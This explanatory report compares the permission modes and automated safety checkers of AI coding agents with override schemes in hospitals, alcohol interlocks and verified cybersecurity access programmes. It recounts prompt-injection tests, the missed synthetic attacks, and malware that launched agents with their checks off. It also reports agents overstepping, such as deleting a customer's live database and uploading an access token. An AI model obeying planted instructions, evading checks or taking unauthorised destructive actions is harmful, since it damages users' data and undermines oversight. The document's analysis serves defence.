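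The fallback hands control to a person in the sessions where the checker has just objected several times. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the checker lacks information about the user's systems, so the user is usually right to approve. But approving these actions without trouble also teaches people to expect false alarms. Codex instead aborts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Stopping takes longer than asking, but it doesn't prompt the user for an approval they might give out of habit.

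Makers also differ on what should happen when the checker fails. Claude Code refuses an action if the server returns no verdict, and Codex doesn't run an action if its review times out. Snowflake's *Permission modes* says that a checker error in the data company's coding agent brings up the normal approval prompt, and calls this failing safe. Refusal looks considerably safer, given how the testers performed.

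### Two human routes around the checker

If the checker refuses an action, a person can still carry it out by switching to another mode or running the command themselves. Anthropic names both options even for the strictest category of actions, which the checker should never approve and which includes sending code or secrets to an outside address.

The user can override a milder block by telling Claude that the action is allowed, but has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. Codex has a similar feature, but an approved action goes back to the reviewer for its one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

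Switching out of auto mode turns off the checker. In Manual mode, human approval replaces it, which the study suggests is usually laxer, even though it sounds stricter. New sessions start in auto mode by default, much as emergency braking comes back on the next time a car is started. But a session can last for hours, so a user who forgets to switch back may go without the checker for most of a day.

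A developer who runs the command personally bypasses the agent. No setting in Claude Code can prevent this, because the computer belongs to the user or their employer and accepts commands from anyone with the right account. By the union rule, a developer's options include everything the account allows without an agent. The checker therefore protects against mistakes by the agent and inattention by the developer, but not against a developer who means harm. To guard against that, a company has to put the limit somewhere the developer doesn't control. For example, the server that stores its code can refuse changes that a second person hasn't approved.

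### Tests with planted instructions

An agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, and an attacker can hide instructions for the agent in a web page or file. This technique is called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test how often it works in different modes. The firm ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, on the versions of the two products available on 17 July 2026.

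| Product and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | 19.03% |

For Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, the percentages correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. Auto-review mode had about 69% fewer successes. Because that mode also keeps the sandbox on, the test doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the reviewer.

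The choice of mode made little difference to how often attacks on Claude Code succeeded. In bypass mode, the success rate was 0.09%, averaged over Anthropic's latest models. If those are the three models Anthropic tested in auto mode, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, which left the checker with almost nothing to catch, so the lack of successes in auto mode is weak evidence that the mode works. It also doesn't show that the risk is zero. The test used only 72 scenarios, and running each one ten times tells testers much less than adding new scenarios would. The true share of scenarios that could succeed might still be as high as 4%.

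The comparison between companies needs more caution than the comparison between modes. Anthropic paid for the test, the firm replaced each company's protected browser connection with its own, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a tougher test of the checker by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The checker missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. OpenAI's reviewer did about as well on a related problem. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped without any attacker involved. They also say that testers still found ways to mislead it, and that they don't expect this kind of system to provide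 guarantees.

### What agents have done without a check

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to restructure a live database. The agents were trying to be helpful but took more initiative than the user intended. These cases are examples of what unchecked actions can do, but readers can't tell from them how often bypass mode leads to such actions, because Anthropic doesn't say which modes the agents were running in.

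In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose service builds software from written requests, deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company was separating test databases from live ones. The customer's instruction was only text in the conversation, and nothing enforced it. Separating the databases moves the limit outside the planner, because an agent working on a test database has no live data to delete.

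Attackers can use a bypass mode too. In August 2025 somebody published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used build tool. The malicious code looked for coding agents on the computer and tried to start them with their permission checks off, to help it search for secrets. Claude Code's warning screen and its rule against entering bypass mid-session offer little protection here, because they are designed for a program started by its owner. Any software running under the user's account can choose a mode at launch, which effectively adds that mode to the attacker's M(p). Making bypass mode unavailable to everyone on a machine would have blocked this method, but not the others available to malicious code that is already running.

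### What administrators can lock

Company administrators can disable bypass mode in Claude Code through centrally managed settings, which Anthropic says users cannot override. They can disable auto mode in a similar way. Anthropic also describes a setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules users have written for themselves, including the broad pre-approvals that many of them have.

Administrators can set deny rules, which apply before the checker sees a request and which users can't lift. They can also give the checker softer rules about what to block, but a developer can cancel one of these with an exception. Anthropic says this combination of softer rules and exceptions is "not a hard policy boundary". Administrators who mistake a softer rule for a firm one have less protection than they would expect from the settings page.

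Codex administrators can prohibit full access, require the automated reviewer, or ban the agent from reading particular files, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. OpenAI uses these controls internally to keep Codex in the sandbox and require approval before it reaches unexpected internet addresses.

As of June 2026, Codex could download these limits when a user signed in and keep a signed copy. If it had no valid copy and the download failed, it ran without them. This lets programmers keep working during a network fault, but it also means the limits can be missing without anyone having decided to remove them. Companies can avoid the problem by installing the limits on each computer, so that Codex doesn't need to download them.

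People can also avoid one product's limits by switching to another, as with drones, so companies that rely on these locks need to control which agents can run on their computers.

### Bypass mode on an isolated machine

Bypass mode is reasonable when the agent can't reach anything that matters. A programmer can run the agent on a copy of the project inside a container (a walled-off environment on a computer) or a virtual machine (a simulated separate computer). If the agent wrecks the copy, the programmer can delete the environment and start again from a fresh one. Approval prompts would then take time without protecting anything. Bypass mode still leaves A(m) as large as the machine permits, but isolation keeps that limit small.

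Isolation suits long jobs particularly well, since nobody has to stay at the computer overnight to answer questions. It can also be useful for a technical reason, because Codex's own sandbox may not work inside some containers. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex with full access inside it.

A container can protect the user's other files, but if it holds passwords and has an open internet connection, a malicious project can steal the passwords from inside it. OpenAI warns that Codex's own credentials can be stolen this way, and recommends full access in a container only for trusted projects. Anthropic advises using bypass mode in containers or virtual machines without internet access.

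Many jobs need the internet at some point, if only to download components. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex therefore starts with a setup phase that has network access and any secrets it needs. The service then removes the secrets and runs the agent offline by default, so there is little to steal while the agent works and no easy way to send it anywhere.

Claude Code doesn't check whether a machine is isolated before it allows bypass mode, except that on Mac and Linux it refuses to start the mode with full administrator rights outside a recognised sandbox. Otherwise, it only recommends isolation, and the user can proceed by dismissing a warning. The invented delivery robot's full-speed mode, by contrast, works only on a test stand. A similar interlock would be harder to build for software, because a program can often detect that it is in a container but not whether the container holds a company's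 only copy of some data.

Isolation also stops offering protection once the work leaves the container. Code that an agent wrote on a throwaway machine may run the next day on a server with access to customers' data, along with any mistakes or planted instructions it contains. Somebody still has to review the finished code first, but one review is a more realistic demand on a person than several hundred approvals along the way.

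## Exceptions that are checked, recorded and limited in time

A developer can reasonably let a coding agent run without prompts on an isolated machine if somebody reviews the finished code. Other organisations make similar but more formal exceptions to their safeguards. They let a known person lift a limit for a stated purpose and a set time, keep a record, and have somebody check the record afterwards. This falls between a limit nobody can lift and an override anyone can use. Police braking switches, drone unlocking and remote authorisation for robotaxis use parts of this approach. Hospitals, interlock programmes for drink-drivers and AI companies rely on it more heavily, with mixed results.

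### What each element deters

Like the keys and passwords on a delivery robot, an identity check stops most outsiders but not a malicious or hurried employee.

Having to state a purpose mostly affects employees who are in a hurry. Typing a reason takes a few seconds, and some people will realise that they don't have one. A malicious employee or an outsider with a stolen password can make one up. But a false reason on file makes it harder for the employee to claim later that they acted by mistake.

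A time limit, such as one that automatically turns emergency braking back on, works best against forgetfulness. It also shortens the period in which a thief can use stolen access, but a malicious employee who knows what to look for may need only two minutes.

A record deters people who expect the organisation to identify them and who have a job, a licence or their freedom to lose. That covers most employees, including many who would otherwise misuse their access out of curiosity or spite. It doesn't deter an outsider using somebody else's account, because the log will show the wrong person's name. It also doesn't deter someone who doesn't expect to survive. Investigators worked out what the Germanwings co-pilot had done largely from the flight recorders, but by then the other 149 people on board were dead. Some lesser harms are also permanent. Although a bank can often reverse a fraudulent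 payment, a hospital can't undo the harm when someone reads a neighbour's diagnosis.

Even the people whom a record could deter will ignore it if they think nobody reads it. The chance that the organisation catches a particular misuse is roughly

P = c × q

where c is the share of exceptions that somebody reviews and q is the chance that the reviewer recognises a misuse. In hospitals, c can become very small.

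### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospital record systems usually give staff access according to their role, and sometimes according to which patients they are treating. These rules fail when a doctor needs to know the allergies of an unconscious patient they have never treated. Most systems therefore have an emergency route, known as "break the glass" or self-authorisation. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the standard version, in which a clinician can override the controls in a true emergency but must give a justification. The system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it later.

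Giving the doctor access first and reviewing it later is clearly right here, because a lockout could kill the patient, while misuse would violate her privacy. Problems arise when staff use emergency access for routine work.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital system that made extensive use of such exceptions. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites a Norwegian study of access control in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through self-authorisation.

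When nearly half of all users take the emergency route, its use is no longer suspicious. A nurse who opens her ex-husband's record leaves the same kind of log entry as a colleague who opens the record of a patient who has just moved to another ward.

#### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose 5,000 employees each use emergency access once a week, and each review takes 10 minutes, enough to check the patient's appointments and the employee's rota. Reviewing every case would take 833 hours a week, or about 24 full-time reviewers working 35 hours each. A hospital with two reviewers could check 420 cases a week, so c would be 8.4%.

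If reviewers recognise half of the misuses they see, P is about 4%. An employee who snoops once will almost certainly get away with it. One who does it ten times has about a 35% chance of getting caught, so the log offers some protection against habitual snooping.

The reviewers' job would also be extremely dull. If five of the 5,000 weekly uses are improper, the two reviewers will see about one misuse every two and a half weeks, among roughly a thousand proper uses. Programmers stop reading approval prompts closely even when problems are much more common than that, so assuming that reviewers recognise half of the misuses may be too optimistic.

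*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. A large hospital could not feasibly audit such logs in full, and checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

Giving staff ordinary access to the records they need every day, so that they use the emergency route only in emergencies, is better than the expensive option of hiring more reviewers. If that cut the number of uses in the example from 5,000 a week to 100, one reviewer could check all of them in under 17 hours. It would also save clinicians the considerable time that, according to the thesis, they spend unblocking information for everyday work. The remedy is much the same for factory guards, where a mode that fits the job removes most of the reason to get around the safeguard.

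#### Letting software pick the cases

Software can also reduce the number of log entries that people have to review. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre. From January to July 2018 it flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating and had no permission to see. That is about two employees a day, few enough for one person to review in a morning. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night, telling them that the access had no known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates patients' privacy. Such an email costs almost nothing to send and shows the employee that the hospital checks the log.

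Such a system needs to know who is treating whom, and hospitals need an emergency route largely because that information is imperfect. It can still be good enough for flagging access, even if it isn't good enough for blocking it. If the list of a patient's carers is out of date, a wrongful flag sends a doctor an annoying email, while a wrongful block could keep the doctor from seeing an allergy. The system mainly misses employees who are on the patient's care team and read more of the record than their work requires.

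### Overrides on alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester connected to a car's ignition. The car won't start if the driver's breath alcohol is at or above a set level, and the driver has to take further tests while the engine is running. Courts and licensing agencies mostly impose interlocks on people who have already driven drunk. An emergency override is therefore available to the same people the interlock is meant to stop, often when they are too impaired to think about what the log will later show.

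NHTSA's *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013) records the argument about whether to allow an override, meaning a way to start the car without a breath test. In 2010 the agency had proposed that any override should work only once per installation, and not at all if the device had malfunctioned. The device would record the use and signal that it needed service.

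The manufacturers disagreed with the proposal and with each other. Consumer Safety Technology opposed any override, calling it "one free pass to drive drunk". Alcohol Countermeasure Systems said that places with overrides typically allowed one per service interval, which would mean about 12 overrides in a two-year programme with a service every 60 days. LifeSafer thought a malfunction was exactly when a driver should have an override.

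LifeSafer was right that a sober driver with a broken device has the best claim to an exception. But this is also when an override is most dangerous, because a broken device can't confirm that the driver is sober. NHTSA left the decision to the states and dropped its proposed test. The final specifications require the device to log any emergency override and every attempt to start the car.

#### An override that keeps the breath test

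Interlocks also lock the ignition for reasons other than alcohol. In Western Australia, the device does this if the driver is seven days late for a scheduled inspection, according to the state Department of Transport's *Alcohol Interlock Scheme*. The driver then has to buy an override code from the service provider and bring the car in within a limited time.

Washington State controls these exceptions particularly carefully. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Lockout override*, the manufacturer may lift a lockout for up to four hours. The driver must activate the override within 20 hours of authorisation, so the exception ends within a day. If nobody services the device in that time, the driver can't have another override until a service centre has inspected it and checked its calibration. The device logs the override, and the manufacturer must report it to the state within seven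 days.

The override lifts the penalty for a missed appointment, but the driver still has to pass every breath test, both to start the car and on the road. The override also can't cancel a temporary lockout or a mandatory waiting period. This largely answers the "free pass" objection, because a drunk driver with a valid code still can't start the car.

A sober friend could still blow into an alcohol interlock for a drunk driver. Victoria, Australia, deals with that by recording who starts the car, usually with a photograph. VicRoads' *Alcohol Interlock Guidelines* (2015) make no provision for an emergency override, and a device that can't operate properly must not let the car start. If the driver reports a fault, the supplier has three business days to fix it. A fault can therefore lock out a sober driver. This is usually tolerable in a city, where the driver can call a taxi or an ambulance,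 but much harder on somebody who lives an hour from the nearest town.

#### What happens to the record

Interlocks produce far more data than anyone could read. LifeSafer told NHTSA that drivers took from 500,000 to more than a million tests a day with the engine running. Washington's overrides should be much easier to review, because a driver normally gets only one before a compulsory inspection and the manufacturer must report each one separately. Capping exceptions therefore limits the reviewers' workload as well as the driver's opportunities to bypass the interlock.

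The record also has consequences that a hospital log often lacks, since the driver is already under official supervision. The Code of Colorado Regulations treats an "unauthorized emergency bypass" as circumvention, along with push-starting the car. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* reports that drivers with more lockouts are more likely to reoffend after the device comes off, and that some states keep the interlock on such drivers for longer. When the article appeared, nobody had shown that these extensions worked in practice.

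None of this helps if a driver uses an override without a breath test and kills somebody on that trip. Only a breath test can stop the first trip, since a log just provides grounds for refusing the driver another override later.

### AI models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions

An AI model that can find flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a criminal exploit them. AI companies therefore make their models refuse some security work and use separate programs, called classifiers, to block risky requests. Both measures also hinder people who defend computers for a living. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered verified users a partial exception to these limits.

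OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. By April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Anthropic was more cautious at first with its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April it said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to deploy models of that class at scale once it had new safeguards (Fortune, 2026). By October, individuals who passed an identity check could apply to use a later Mythos model for defensive work.

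Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI has two, under the name Daybreak:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws |
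| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research |

#### What the companies check and what stays blocked

Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. A company's own red team must supply much more, including proof of its security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

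Approval lifts only some of the limits. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, also stay in force. OpenAI keeps some cybersecurity safeguards even in Daybreak Red. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, refuse Daybreak Blue users as much as usual.

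OpenAI also leaves the exception off by default. An administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and in the Codex app the user then has to switch it on. These steps prevent people from entering the less restricted mode by accident, as does the extra button press for full speed on an industrial robot.

The two companies are less strict about stated purposes and time limits than hospitals and interlock programmes are. A clinician gives a reason each time she opens a record, but one approved description of a security team's work can cover thousands of requests. The model usually can't verify whether the user has permission to attack a particular system. Neither company sets a fixed end date for approvals, although Anthropic says it can narrow or withdraw them at any time. The companies' programmes therefore depend heavily on the initial identity check and on monitoring.

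#### Monitoring, and who can avoid it

Anthropic requires most participants to let it store their data so it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. The hospital's monitoring system works the same way, and nothing else would be practical with so many requests.

However, organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it when they use the programme internally. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers more, but a trusted company can still have a malicious employee. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on infrastructure they control, which would at least preserve a record. OpenAI handles data retention separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include an exemption.

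Speed is a bigger problem here than in a hospital. An agent can steal data overnight, and a person who reviews the flag in the morning can't undo the theft. Monitoring can lead to a ban or an arrest, but the most destructive actions must be blocked before they happen, so Anthropic is right to keep them off limits in every tier.

#### Stolen accounts and insiders

A verified account is worth stealing because it carries permissions that the thief could never get himself, so OpenAI and Anthropic are making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, and gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers to replace the keys that connect their software to its models at least every seven days. If a key is replaced every seven days, one stolen at a random moment would work for another three and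 a half days on average, which is a long time for an agent that can run continuously. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting these keys from Defense Access customers and will require logins that resist phishing.

These measures work well against an attacker who has tricked a user into giving up a password, but less well against malicious software on a computer where the user has already logged in, because the software's requests come from the right account on the right machine.

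To guard against misuse by insiders, Anthropic relies on background checks and small teams in its upper tiers. The checks can't identify someone who would misuse access but has never done anything wrong before. Only people on the team named in the application can have access. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit, which should make administrators keep track of the number of users.

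Defense Access has a more obvious gap, because on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to every user and the customer can't restrict it to security staff. In the union rule's notation, M(p) includes the less restricted mode for the receptionist too. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for simplicity, since the tier is the least permissive of the three, but larger companies would be better off with a plan that lets them assign access by role.

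#### Independent researchers

People outside the company find many security flaws by looking for them. These researchers can apply only for the lower tier at either company, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have Daybreak Red as an exception. A skilled researcher working alone therefore gets less help writing an exploit than a junior employee on an approved team.

The companies respond that the lower tier covers most defensive work. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days, and its ordinary models review code and patch known flaws without verification. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon, though the programme then had only one level. Small testing firms can also qualify for Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year, have at least two certified testers and can document their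 services and recent work.

In October, Anthropic also gave reasons for turning organisations away, including doubts about who an applicant is, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities, and the risk that a government compels an organisation to hand over access. Those concerns are legitimate, but refusals based on them will most affect researchers in certain countries, whatever the researchers' own intentions.

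Individual researchers may warrant caution because they have no employer to supervise them or vouch for their work. The software's owner could do some of this. A company that pays outsiders to find flaws could confirm that a named researcher may attack one product until a certain date, and the AI company could lift its restrictions for that product until then. It would be hard to ensure that the researcher's requests concern that product, since the same exploit may work on other companies' systems.
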